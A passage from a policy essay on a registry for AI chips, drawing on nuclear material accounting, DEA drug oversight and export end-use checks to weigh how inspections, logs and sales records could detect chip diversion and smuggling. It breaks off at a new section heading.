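She then looks for chips that aren't on the list, starting with the site's electricity use. At the rate Sastry and colleagues give for a large cluster, each H100 and its share of the server need about 1.25 kilowatts, so the site should draw about 20 megawatts before cooling. If the meter shows 26, the extra 6 megawatts could be powering 4,800 unregistered chips or just ordinary servers, so she follows the power cables to find out.

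This test is crude. A hundred hidden chips would use only 125 kilowatts, or 0.6% of the expected load, and the load can easily vary by more than that as the chips' workload changes. A low reading doesn't prove theft either, because the chips may be idle.

An inspector can learn from the network what the site is capable of. Suppose the company has told the registrar that it only runs finished models for customers, work that usually needs one server or a few at a time. If she finds fast links joining all 2,000 servers, the site could also train a large model, which would take much longer over slow links. She also looks for cables to neighboring buildings, which might contain more chips. The staff could rewire everything after she leaves, so she photographs the layout to let the next inspector check for changes.

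By evening, the inspector can be fairly confident that nearly all the registered chips were there that day and that the site had no large hidden cluster on the same power supply. She still doesn't know which models the chips have trained, because each new job overwrites an accelerator's memory. At half their capacity, 16,000 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in about 35 hours, so the company could use a weekend to complete a run that MIRI's agreement would ban, and the next routine visit would be six months away.

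### What the logs would add

Large data centers assign jobs to chips with scheduling software that can record who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. The inspector could ask for these logs and look for jobs large enough to break the rules. She would need nearly complete logs, because a run of 10^24 operations would take less than 5% of the chip-hours this site can supply in a month.

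The company could also delete a job from its logs, so the inspector can compare the logs with other evidence, such as the utility's meter readings, customers' bills and the amount of network traffic. None of these would identify a prohibited run by itself, but a company that falsified its logs would have to make them agree with all the other records. The meter readings are the easiest to check because another company produces them.

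An attested record is a log entry that the chip signs with its secret key. It can include a digital fingerprint of the program the chip ran. The record is harder to falsify because the signature no longer matches if the operator changes the entry. If each entry also contains the fingerprint of the one before it, the operator can't remove an entry from the middle of the log without being detected.

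The same program can train a permitted model or a prohibited one, depending on the data and how long it runs. To tell them apart, the inspector would need attested records of the model and the data as well as the program, and probably a way to rerun part of the work, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. Attested records also don't cover chips that aren't on the list, so someone still has to check the racks in person.

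### Customers' data and developers' secrets

Unless the owner agrees in writing, a DEA investigator may not inspect a drug company's financial data, pricing data, or any sales data except shipping data. These limits are set by statute (21 U.S.C. § 880, 2013), so the DEA can't remove them by changing its regulations. With the same limits, a chip inspector could learn that 1,000 accelerators had arrived from a distributor in March without learning what they cost.

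However, if a chip law copied the limits word for word, inspectors could not see how much each customer uses. A cloud company that rents out its chips ships nothing, so a record that one customer used 50 million chip-hours would count as sales data, which inspectors could not see. Such records are one of the easiest ways to notice a very large training run. A chip law should let inspectors see how many chip-hours each large customer bought, but keep the price private.

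The limits on drug inspections also protect the wrong secrets for an AI developer. They let a DEA investigator examine a manufacturer's processes, but a developer's most valuable secrets are its training methods and model weights. U.S. pesticide law is a better template because its provision on inspecting records excludes personnel and research data as well as the commercial data that the drug law excludes. The research exclusion does not cover data on pesticides that a company has registered or applied to register.

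A chip law could use the same structure. If a developer applied for approval of a training run, inspectors could examine that run's size, dates and purpose, but not the developer's other research. The weights from both could stay private unless a verifier had a specific reason to test them. But a company hiding a prohibited run would call it ordinary research, so inspectors would still need the number of chips and hours used for every job, including those that didn't require approval.

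The registrar could give small customers more privacy by assigning each of them a code, which every cloud company would use in its logs instead of a name. Inspectors could add up the chip-hours under one code to see whether a customer had split a large run among several companies. They would ask for the name only if the total passed the legal threshold, and would need a subpoena to get it.

### Chips in another country

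An American warrant gives an inspector no authority in Malaysia. To check on exported goods, the US government relies mainly on BIS's end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether it has the goods and is using them as promised. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), a specialist chooses a shipment and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer then arranges the visit through the American embassy and the host government.

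The officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is following the rules, and "unfavorable" means there are signs it isn't. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer wouldn't cooperate or the officer couldn't find its office. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS made 676 checks that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. It rated 544 of them favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94, or about 14%, unverified.

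So a foreign buyer may know the officer is coming, whereas an NRC licensee often won't. The buyer can also refuse to let her in. BIS can respond by putting the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes further purchases harder. This is a serious threat to a company that wants to keep buying chips, but much less of one to a shell company that has received a shipment and doesn't intend to order another.

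An exporter could get better access by writing it into the contract. The buyer would agree to unannounced visits and regular signed replies from the chips, and the seller would stop deliveries and repairs if the buyer refused. The host government would also have to allow the visits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 describes agreements that let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia invest in advanced American chips under security conditions. The US government could make a right of entry a condition of any similar future agreement.

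### How many inspectors a registry would need

| | NRC, fuel facilities | DEA | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 26 full-time equivalents for oversight (2027 request) | 2,441 diversion-control positions of all kinds (2026) | 299 enforcement positions, 25 officials overseas (July 2026) |
| Who is covered | 10 fuel facilities and 10 other licensees | Over 2.2 million registrants | Exporters, and buyers in many countries |
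| Visits | Typically one or two accounting inspections a year at each site | 1,827 scheduled investigations (2025) | 1,840 end-use checks (2025) |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has more fuel-facility staff than fuel-facility licensees, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Their work includes safety and construction inspections as well as accounting. A separate group of 44 people oversees medical, industrial and academic users of radioactive material, and expects to make about 434 routine safety inspections in 2027.

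In the same budget, the NRC is requesting seven full-time equivalents and about $1.6 million for related security work and the yearly reconciliation of the National Source Tracking System, its register of dangerous radioactive sources. That excludes the computer system and the licensees' own work. Still, the figures suggest that a government can reconcile a register of numbered objects with a small staff, and that most of the inspectors' time would go to visits.

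The DEA can visit only a tiny fraction of the businesses and people it registers. If it spread its 1,827 scheduled investigations evenly, each of the 2.2 million registrants in the Department of Justice budget would see an investigator about once every 1,200 years. Instead, it concentrates on the top of the supply chain. It aims to inspect every manufacturer of Schedule I and II drugs and every distributor of Schedule I drugs once a year. It visits other manufacturers and distributors as circumstances require, based partly on their compliance records. A chip registrar could likewise visit the largest data centers every year and choose among the others by risk.

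BIS made its 1,840 checks in 73 countries, an average of about 25 in each. All but 54 came after the goods had shipped. The checks covered every kind of controlled export, so only some could have involved AI chips.

Export control officers posted abroad carried out about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,620. According to a June 2026 amendment submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), BIS had only 11 of these officers in 2025, which would mean nearly 150 checks each. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, gives the higher figure of 25 officials overseas, which may reflect recent hiring or a broader definition. He told Congress that his enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle," and asked for 669 enforcement positions and 65 officials overseas.

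Most of the new staff would work domestically. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports that the request includes 290 more enforcement agents inside the United States. Congress might also want to see a longer-term plan before giving BIS a chip registry. GAO, the congressional audit agency, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 without such a plan.

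The size of a chip inspectorate depends mostly on how many data centers it covers. If a registry includes 500 data centers and sends two inspectors to each for a week, twice a year, the visits take 2,000 inspector-weeks a year. If each inspector can spend about 22 weeks a year at sites, with the rest going to travel, preparation and reports, the registry needs about 90 inspectors, almost a third as many people as BIS now has for all export enforcement. With 5,000 data centers, it would need about 900, more than the entire enforcement staff Kessler requested.

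The companies could pay for the inspections through fees, as drug registrants do. BIS's enforcement budget is $122 million, or about $408,000 per position. At that rate, 90 inspectors would cost about $37 million a year. Splitting that among 500 data centers would make the annual fee about $73,000 each, a little more than the price of two H100s.

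## What the records show about detecting diversion

No government has run a chip registry, so the best evidence on whether one would catch diversion is what regulators of nuclear material and drugs have caught and missed. These regulators have failed because nobody had the data, because an agency had the data but didn't analyze it, or because an agency didn't fix a weakness that auditors had found. A registry supplies data, but it can't make up for poor analysis or slow enforcement.

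### Two hundred pounds of uranium

In 1965, the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) couldn't account for more than 200 pounds of weapons-grade uranium at its plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*. That is more than fifteen times the amount that puts a plant in the NRC's strictest category today.

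NUMEC's plant converted uranium hexafluoride into materials for reactor fuel and recovered uranium from scrap, so uranium could be lost at many points. NUMEC took periodic inventories and the Atomic Energy Commission surveyed the plant's accounts, but neither could explain the shortage.

Later investigators also couldn't determine what had happened to NUMEC's missing uranium. According to the NRC document *Inquiry into the Testimony of the Executive*, GAO issued a report on NUMEC's accounting in June 1967 at the request of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Some people suspected that the uranium had gone to Israel's nuclear weapons program. The Federation of American Scientists calls the evidence for this circumstantial and says that a secret 1978 GAO review, since declassified, didn't settle the question. Thomas (2017), in *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago*,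 suggests that the only way to find out may be to dig up an old nuclear waste dump.

The accounts at Apollo showed that uranium was missing but not whether the cause was theft, waste or poor measurement. A chip registry would at least identify each missing chip, though it couldn't show where to look for it.

### Fuel rods that nobody counted

Reactor fuel is easier to count than loose uranium because the operator receives it in assemblies, each with a serial number. An assembly is a bundle of 36 to 289 thin metal rods. It resembles a server with its chips inside, and the fuel becomes harder to track once someone takes the assembly apart.

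GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2005) describes how the Millstone plant in Connecticut lost track of two used fuel rods. In 1974, workers left the two damaged rods out when they reassembled a used fuel assembly, and put them in a separate container in the storage pool. Records from 1979 and 1980 show the rods there, but later maps of the pool show neither the rods nor the container. The plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, didn't notice the discrepancy until November 2000, when its staff were reconciling the records before moving fuel into dry storage.

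Nobody ever found the rods. The company concluded that it had shipped them to a low-level waste site in South Carolina, and in February 2002 the NRC agreed that this was most likely. That June the NRC fined the company $288,000 for failing to account for the rods and for reporting the loss late.

NRC rules require an inventory of spent fuel every year, so Millstone's staff should have had about twenty chances to notice the loss. Even if each count had only a 15% chance of revealing it, the chance that twenty independent counts would all miss it is about 4% (0.85^20 ≈ 0.04). More likely, the counts weren't independent, and the staff checked the same things each year without looking for loose rods, so repeating the count didn't help.

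After Millstone, the NRC looked for similar problems at other plants. Starting in November 2003, it had the inspectors stationed at each nuclear plant ask more questions about fuel accounting, and NRC (2005) credits these checks with discoveries at two more plants. At Vermont Yankee in April 2004, inspectors found that the plant had never verified the contents of a container at the bottom of the pool during its annual inventory. Two pieces of fuel rod, about 9 and 18 inches long, should have been inside but weren't. In July, the company found them in an aluminum cylinder elsewhere in the pool. A company representative told GAO that the search and the review of what had gone wrong cost several million dollars, far more than Millstone's fine.

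That same month, the Humboldt Bay plant in California reported conflicting records about three 18-inch rod pieces. One record from 1968 showed them in the pool, while another showed the whole assembly had left for reprocessing in 1969. Staff found the conflict while checking the pool before moving fuel into dry storage, and by early 2005 they still hadn't conclusively located the pieces.

NRC inspectors reviewed 70 sites and found that 65 had removed rods from assemblies or rebuilt assemblies. At least 19 had two or more weaknesses in their accounting programs. The rules didn't require plants to track individual rods or specify how to conduct a physical inventory. An NRC official told GAO that nobody had thought the term "physical inventory" needed defining, because it belonged to a "first course in accounting." One plant's annual inventory was an office review of paperwork, and another's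 covered only material that had moved since the last audit.

A chip law should therefore define what it means to count chips. If it doesn't, some companies will count servers and assume that each still has eight chips. Chips outside servers, such as spares, failed chips and those waiting for repair, are the most likely to disappear from the records.

### What the opioid data could have shown

During the opioid crisis, the DEA could see in its ARCOS database how many oxycodone tablets each pharmacy bought. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) examined the agency's response between fiscal years 2010 and 2017 and concluded that it had been slow to act on the rise in opioid diversion since 2000. The review found that the DEA had not used its data systems or its strongest administrative enforcement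 tools effectively, and that its policies had not held registrants accountable.

The DEA raised the oxycodone production quota by 400% between 2002 and 2013, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Justice Department slams DEA for allowing dramatic oxycodone production increase* (2019).

An inventory would have missed much of this diversion. Suppose a pharmacy in a town of 4,000 people buys 1.2 million oxycodone tablets in a year, or 300 for every resident. A few corrupt doctors write the prescriptions, and dealers send people to collect the tablets. The pharmacy has a prescription for every tablet it dispensed, so it can account for all of them and has no loss to report. The case would not appear among the roughly 37,000 detailed loss reports the DEA received in 2018. But comparing the pharmacy's purchases with the town's population would show that something was wrong.

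A chip registrar could look for similar patterns by comparing chip sales with power supplies. For example, a company in Malaysia might buy 12,000 H100s for a data center with a 5-megawatt power supply, which is enough for about 4,000. Without the comparison, the registrar would not see the discrepancy, even if every sale was recorded correctly and the company had not yet missed an inventory count.

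The DEA also had trouble collecting companies' reports of suspicious orders. Distributors had to file them, but the agency's central database contained reports from only eight registrants, according to Southeast Texas Record's *Inspector general examines DEA's role in opioid epidemic*. The DEA's field divisions couldn't find the missing reports when the Inspector General asked them to. Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019) adds that in 2007 the agency stopped using a database of medical examiners' findings, which could have shown where people were dying. If companies must report to a chip registrar, all the reports should go to one place, and someone should check which companies have never sent any.

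Companies can also use official approval as a defense. Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019) reports that drug companies, facing thousands of lawsuits, argued that the DEA had permitted them to make so many pills. A chip seller could similarly argue that its customer was registered and the registrar had accepted the transfer. The law would need to state that registration doesn't excuse a seller from investigating an order that makes no sense.

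It is hard to say how much harm better analysis would have prevented. The Anchorage Daily News reports more than 400,000 deaths over twenty years, but many died from heroin or illegally made fentanyl, which never passed through a registered pharmacy. Others took pills a doctor had prescribed for them in good faith. Sales data could have helped the DEA find the worst pharmacies, but it couldn't have ended the crisis by itself.

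### Licenses for companies that didn't exist

In 2003, GAO reported that nobody knew how many sealed radioactive sources there were in the United States, because regulators tracked licensees rather than sources. It also counted more than 1,300 incidents of lost, stolen or abandoned sources since 1998. The NRC later introduced its National Source Tracking System, but the system covered only the two most dangerous of five categories and left out category 3 sources, which are still dangerous.

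GAO has repeatedly tested whether fictitious companies could obtain radioactive material.

| Year | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | GAO's investigators obtained a license and agreements to buy devices containing, in total, a dangerous quantity of material | The NRC suspended its licensing program and issued stricter guidance within two weeks |
| 2016 | Regulators refused licenses to two fictitious companies but granted one to a third, which secured commitments for enough category 3 material to make up a category 2 quantity | More training for officials, and in 2019 firmer guidance on visits to unknown applicants |
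| 2022 | GAO's shell companies bought a category 3 quantity from each of two sellers | The NRC drafted a rule but did not adopt it |

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) shows that an agency can respond quickly to an embarrassing test. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) suggests that the stricter guidance helped, because officials who visited the premises and asked questions refused two of the three applicants. In the third case, the official accepted the company's assurances. One failure in three tests proves that a weakness exists, but the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 91%.

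GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) recommended that sellers confirm every category 3 license with the regulator before delivery. The NRC's commissioners tied 2–2 in March 2024 on whether to propose a rule requiring this, and the agency had done nothing further as of March 2026. It also does not plan to add category 3 sources to the tracking system. A bill introduced in February 2025 would force the NRC to act on category 3, but it was still in committee a year later. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) found that the NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations on radioactive material that GAO had made since 2012. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) found that the NRC had implemented none of the nine recommendations GAO had prioritized in May 2025.

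The two agencies partly disagree about what counts as serious harm. The NRC considers deaths and other health effects from a dirty bomb when it sets its rules. GAO also wants it to consider the economic damage if people had to abandon a contaminated city center for years. Lighter controls for category 3 are easier to defend if only deaths and illness count.

A chip registry should record small sales as well as large ones, or a smuggler could exploit the same gap by splitting an order among several sellers. Sellers should also have to confirm a buyer's registration with the registrar instead of accepting a copy of a document. This check would take seconds by computer.

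### How many chips have smugglers taken?

Public information about smuggled chips is even poorer than the information about sealed sources was in 2003. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its median estimate, which the CAIS Action Fund cites, is about 140,000.

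Computing time varies widely across this range. If 40% of a chip's capacity goes to useful work, as assumed earlier, 140,000 H100s in one place could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks, while 10,000 would need more than nine months. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired that year.

They reached their estimate by simulating two kinds of smuggling many times, with a range of values for each uncertain number. Small sellers are the better documented kind, and the calculation for them is

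chips per year = sellers × chips per seller per month × 12

Journalists had counted about 70 sellers in China who openly advertised banned chips, and had verified 25 of them. The model uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The total is about 7,800 chips a year at the low end of both ranges and 1.8 million at the high end.

The result depends heavily on how many chips each seller handles. News reports imply an average of about 200 a year, or 17 a month. If all 70 sellers handled that many, the total would be 14,000, a tenth of the median estimate of 140,000. That total is probably too low, since the reports also describe single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, which already add up to 9,200. Still, much of the difference between the two totals comes from a judgment that typical sellers handle more chips than the reported average.

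In the other kind of smuggling, a cloud company in Southeast Asia buys chips for a real data center and sends many on to China. The model allows for between one and ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips and diverting 40% to 99% of them. Journalists had reported much less about this method, so the model gives only a 20% chance that it was used on a large scale alongside the small sellers.

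Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. The founder of a Chinese start-up had separately guessed that there were more than 100,000 in the country. Both figures are close to Grunewald and Fist's median estimate, but neither supports it strongly. They warn that some of the listings may be fake, and the founder's figure was not based on a count. They also say they focused on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail, which could make their estimate too high.

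In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. It gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024. Epoch AI thinks the prediction of larger operations came true, based on investigations by several newspapers. The median estimate for 2024 has since risen from 12,500 to 140,000, but it is hard to know how much of the increase comes from more smuggling and how much from better information about it.

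Prosecutions give firmer evidence about particular shipments. In early 2025, Singapore authorities arrested three people accused of misrepresenting the final destination of $390 million worth of servers sent to Malaysia. In one reported smuggling deal, 2,400 H100s sold for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, the Singapore case would involve about 7,800 chips, less than 6% of the median estimate for 2024. American prosecutors have since obtained guilty pleas from the Super Micro contractor and, in a separate case, a Texas man. Nobody can work out the total from these cases without knowing what share of smugglers get caught.

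The 2,400-chip deal also shows when a count would have helped. A broker reportedly helped a Chinese buyer set up a Malaysian company and rent space in a data center, where the chips stayed for some weeks in case Nvidia sent an inspector before they went on to China. An inspector counting the chips soon after delivery would have found nothing wrong, but three months later would have found empty racks, unless the smugglers had substituted something. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Allen cites another investigation, in which smugglers who knew an inspection was coming presented servers with copied serial numbers.

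Grunewald and Fist propose a limited registry for chips abroad to get better data. An owner who moved or transferred more than 100 controlled chips in any three months would have to report their serial numbers, the new owner and location, and any chips declared lost to BIS. An owner could still move 100 chips every quarter, or 400 a year, without reporting it. BIS would have to look for groups of small companies that together moved thousands.

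### When no news is not good news

In 1988, the NRC stopped routinely inspecting spent fuel accounting at power plants. It considered the fuel too heavy and radioactive to steal, and officials later told GAO that nobody had found any accounting problems at the time. But the two Millstone rods had already been missing from the plant's maps for years. The lack of reported losses helped persuade the NRC to end the inspections, which made it less likely to learn of any losses.

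Nvidia's chief executive made a similar inference in 2025 when he said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Grunewald and Fist point out that a lack of detailed data doesn't rule out large-scale smuggling. Chip companies are well placed to collect such data, but the law gives them little incentive to do more than the minimum, and BIS has little capacity to collect the data itself.

How much a clean report should reassure us depends on the chance that the check would have found a loss. Let p be the probability, before the check, that chips are missing, and q the chance that the check would reveal it. If the check never raises a false alarm, then the probability that chips are missing after a clean result is

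p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a site has lost chips. If a thorough inspection with a 95% chance of detecting the loss finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.6%. If a quick look at the paperwork with a 20% chance of detecting the loss finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 8%. If the check can't detect the loss at all, as at Vermont Yankee when nobody verified the container's contents, the probability stays at 10%.

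The ways in which past losses came to light offer some guidance about which checks work.

| Case | What was missing | How it came to light | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | More than 200 pounds of weapons-grade uranium | Inventories and government surveys of the accounts, 1965 | Unknown |
| Millstone | Two fuel rods | Records check before fuel was due to move, 2000 | Probably went to a waste site |
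| Vermont Yankee | Two rod pieces | Inspectors' questions, 2004 | Turned up in the same pool |
| Humboldt Bay | Three rod pieces | Check of the pool before fuel was due to move, 2004 | Still unresolved in early 2005 |
| Malaysian data center | 2,400 H100s | Journalists' interviews and documents, 2024 | Reportedly went to China |

Routine annual counts revealed none of the three losses at power plants. Staff discovered two of the losses because they had to know what fuel was there before moving it. This supports requiring a full count of a data center's chips whenever the data center moves or changes hands, as well as once a year.

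A large number of reported losses is also hard to interpret. ASIS International's *GAO* reports 4,356 nuclear materials events between 2013 and 2023, or about 400 a year, a category that includes lost and stolen material. If the number doubled, it could mean that security had worsened or that more companies were following the reporting rules. In its first years, a chip registry would probably record far more missing chips than anyone had known about. Politicians might take this as a sign of failure, even though it would partly be the result of holders reporting honestly.

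The best way to measure a registry's chance of detecting a loss is to test it. The registrar could arrange with a company's management to remove twenty chips without telling the staff who count them. If the staff found the loss in all of ten such tests, the registrar could be 95% confident that the chance of detection was at least 74%. GAO's fictitious companies provided this kind of evidence about licensing, which annual inventories at nuclear plants could not have provided about detecting losses. A chip law could require a few such tests each year, along with attempts by fictitious buyers to register.

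### What each side can fairly claim

Supporters of a registry can fairly say that losses are found only when somebody looks for them. The NRC's extra checks began in November 2003 and by the following July had helped to reveal problems at two plants that nobody had noticed for decades. Supporters can also point to the estimate of 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips. A government that doesn't know where in that range the true number falls will struggle to decide how much to spend on enforcement, or to find out whether the spending works.

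The small number of known nuclear thefts doesn't prove that nuclear accounting prevents diversion, because uranium plants also have guards and few people want to steal spent fuel that could kill them. Tighter rules haven't stopped thefts of more portable material. GAO identified four thefts between 2006 and 2012 of radiography cameras that use high-risk radioactive sources to test pipeline welds, even though the NRC had increased its security requirements.

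Opponents of a chip registry can fairly say that governments often do little with the information they already have. The DEA had years of sales data while opioid diversion grew, and the NRC still hasn't closed a gap that GAO exploited with fictitious companies in 2016 and 2022. They can add that smugglers have already fooled people who came to check serial numbers. If Congress created a registry without paying anyone to analyze the data, honest companies would bear the cost of reporting and smugglers would face little risk of being caught.

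The Inspector General criticized the DEA for failing to use opioid sales records effectively, which implies that the records could have helped. Sales records for chips might be easier to analyze, because there are far fewer large data centers than pharmacies, and most operators can't hide how much electrical capacity their data centers have.

Deterrence may be a registry's main benefit, but it leaves no record. No one can count the thefts that didn't happen because a manager expected someone to check the racks. Deterrence also depends on what potential thieves expect to happen after the registrar receives an alert. A registrar could influence those expectations by publishing how many alerts it received each year, how many it investigated, and how long the oldest open alert had been waiting.

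## Where scale, fungibility and dual use break the comparison

Around 2020, 157 American organizations had to keep nuclear accounting records, while more than 2.2 million people and businesses are now registered with the DEA. The number of registrants in a chip registry could be close to either figure, because a handful of companies own most AI chips and a great many others own the rest.

### Twenty million chips, mostly in a few hands

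The five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The table compares Epoch AI's estimates with US government figures for nuclear material and drugs.

| | Nuclear material | Controlled drugs | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | One enrichment company (about 2020) | Any company the DEA registers to manufacture | Five main designers; TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips |
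| Holders | 157 with record-keeping duties (about 2020) | Over 2.2 million registrants | Unknown, but five companies own 71% of computing power |
| Sites | 10 fuel facilities, plus reactors and other licensees | Normally one for each registration | Unknown, but 86 sites hold about 44% of computing power |
| Units | Grams, or numbered items | Tablets and packages of each product | About 20 million chips |

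TSMC could give a registrar nearly complete production figures, so at the production stage chips resemble enriched uranium more than drugs. The main gap is Huawei, which uses a separate manufacturing chain because of US export controls and accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025. The 98.5% coverage that Alexander reports for Plan A leaves only 1.5% of chips untracked, a quarter of Huawei's share that year, so no registry could reach it without China's cooperation.

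Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A registrar could therefore cover most of that computing power by dealing with five companies. The DEA cannot do the same, since more than 1.9 million of its registrants are individual practitioners.

The largest sites are also growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the leading machine of March 2025 at about 0.3 gigawatts and projects that, if growth continues at the pace it measured, the leading machine of June 2030 will have 2 million chips and need 9 gigawatts. By the sampling formula used earlier, an inspector who wanted a 95% chance of noticing 2,800 missing chips among 2 million would have to check about 2,140. That is twenty times as many as at a site with 100,000 chips, but at five minutes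 each, the checks would still take only about 180 hours.

An American registry could cover most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. But the remaining 18% includes computing power in the Southeast Asian data centers that smugglers have used, so a purely American registry would be weakest where diversion is most likely.

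The registrar would also have to decide whose name goes on each entry. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a technology company may share ownership of a data center with its developer or outside investors, and may pledge the chips as collateral for a loan. The simplest rule is to register whoever possesses the chips and list the owners and lenders separately. A lender that seized 5,000 chips from a bankrupt company would have to report the transfer, as a buyer would.

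### How small a holding should count

The number of registrants depends on the smallest holding the law covers. Suppose the world has 10 million chips of equal speed. Five companies together own 7.1 million, 50 own 36,000 each, 400 own 1,800 each, 3,000 own 100 each, and 20,000 own four each.

| Smallest holding that counts | Registrants | Share of chips registered | Chips left out |
|---|---|---|---|
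| 100,000 chips | 5 | 71% | 2.9 million |
| 10,000 chips | 55 | 89% | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 chips | 455 | 96.2% | 380,000 |
| 17 chips | 3,455 | 99.2% | 80,000 |
| 1 chip | 23,455 | 100% | None |

President Biden's 2023 order is a precedent for the first row. As Ansari describes it, the order applied to clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s. The 17-chip row corresponds to MIRI's limit.

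In this example, 98.5% coverage would leave 150,000 chips untracked. To reach it, the registry would have to include the 455 holders with at least 1,000 chips and about 2,300 of the holders with 100 each. Adding those smaller holders would raise coverage by 2.3 percentage points and make the number of registrants six times as large.

The danger from the missing 150,000 chips depends on who has them. If they were H100s in one place, running at 40% utilization, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 19 days. The same number spread among thousands of small companies and universities would be far less dangerous, because someone would first have to buy or rent them all. Regulators should therefore worry more about 150,000 hidden chips than about 150,000 that fall below the registry's threshold.

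Smuggled chips may already exceed that margin. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. It estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power had been sold by then, so the median is about 3.3% of the total. Even if the authorities located every chip that wasn't smuggled, they would have to find more than half of the smuggled ones to leave only 1.5% missing. That might be possible with help from the Chinese government, which could question the buyers.

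Nobody can confirm what share of chips a registry covers without knowing how many exist. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports, and in most of its ranges the highest figure is about twice the lowest. If the true stock could be anywhere from 8 to 12 million, a registry with 7.88 million chips might cover anywhere from 66% to 98.5% of them. Production records from TSMC would narrow the range a great deal, and a registry ought to obtain them before anyone quotes a percentage.

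The nuclear model suits the largest holders because there are few of them. An authority with 55 or even 455 registrants could approve a control plan for each one and visit it every year. With more than 23,000, the authority would have to work more like the DEA, relying on sellers' reports and visiting few of the small holders.

### Every chip has a number, but chip-hours don't

Goods are fungible when one unit can take the place of another. A uranium plant can pour powder from two suppliers into one blender, and afterwards nobody can tell which supplier any given gram came from. Tablets of the same kind are also interchangeable, so a pharmacist who stole 60 could replace them with 60 bought illegally, and the count would still be correct.

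A manager who swapped one chip for another would leave the wrong serial number in the rack, so the NRC's register of sealed radioactive sources remains the best model for tracking the chips themselves.

The work that chips do is much more fungible than the chips. A developer that can't get H100s can use a larger number of slower chips or a smaller number of faster ones, from a different maker and in a different country. Estimates from Epoch AI show how little a plain count of chips reveals about computing power:

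| Chips sold or shipped in one quarter | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, late 2024 | 325,000 | 49,000 |
| Amazon Trainium1 and Inferentia, early 2024 | 250,000 | 48,000 |
| AMD MI300X, early 2024 | 34,000 | 46,000 |

(Epoch AI describes the Amazon estimate as more speculative.)

A registry therefore has to record each chip's model and add up computing power as well as units. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform. By this measure, a Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. The measure compares only rated speeds, and real performance also depends on memory and on how fast the chips can exchange data.

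The choice of unit can greatly affect measured growth. Using an index that accounts for memory and communication, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. An authority concerned about how many agents a hidden data center could run would underestimate the growth if it counted only operations. It might need one unit for training and another for running finished models.

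Chips also accumulate because, unlike tablets, they aren't used up. They generally last several years, and Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because there are so few compared with the number sold.

The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of individual chips about 1.6-fold. This suggests that the number of chips sold grows about 1.56-fold a year (2.5/1.6). If these trends continued and no chips were retired, chips more than two years old would make up about 41% of the entries in a registry (1/1.56²) but only 16% of the registered computing power (1/2.5²).

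It would be reasonable to require reports on old chips less often, but not to stop requiring them. Epoch AI found that developers typically publish their last frontier model trained on a given chip 3.9 years after the chip's release. The chip may then go to a smaller company that is harder to find. On Epoch AI's figures, about 51 of Nvidia's A100s, which date from 2020, match the computing power of the sixteen H100s in MIRI's limit.

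This favors the nuclear model, which tracks fuel even after use. The Millstone plant lost its two rods after they had become waste, and chips are likely to disappear in the same way once their owners no longer value them.

### Misuse without movement

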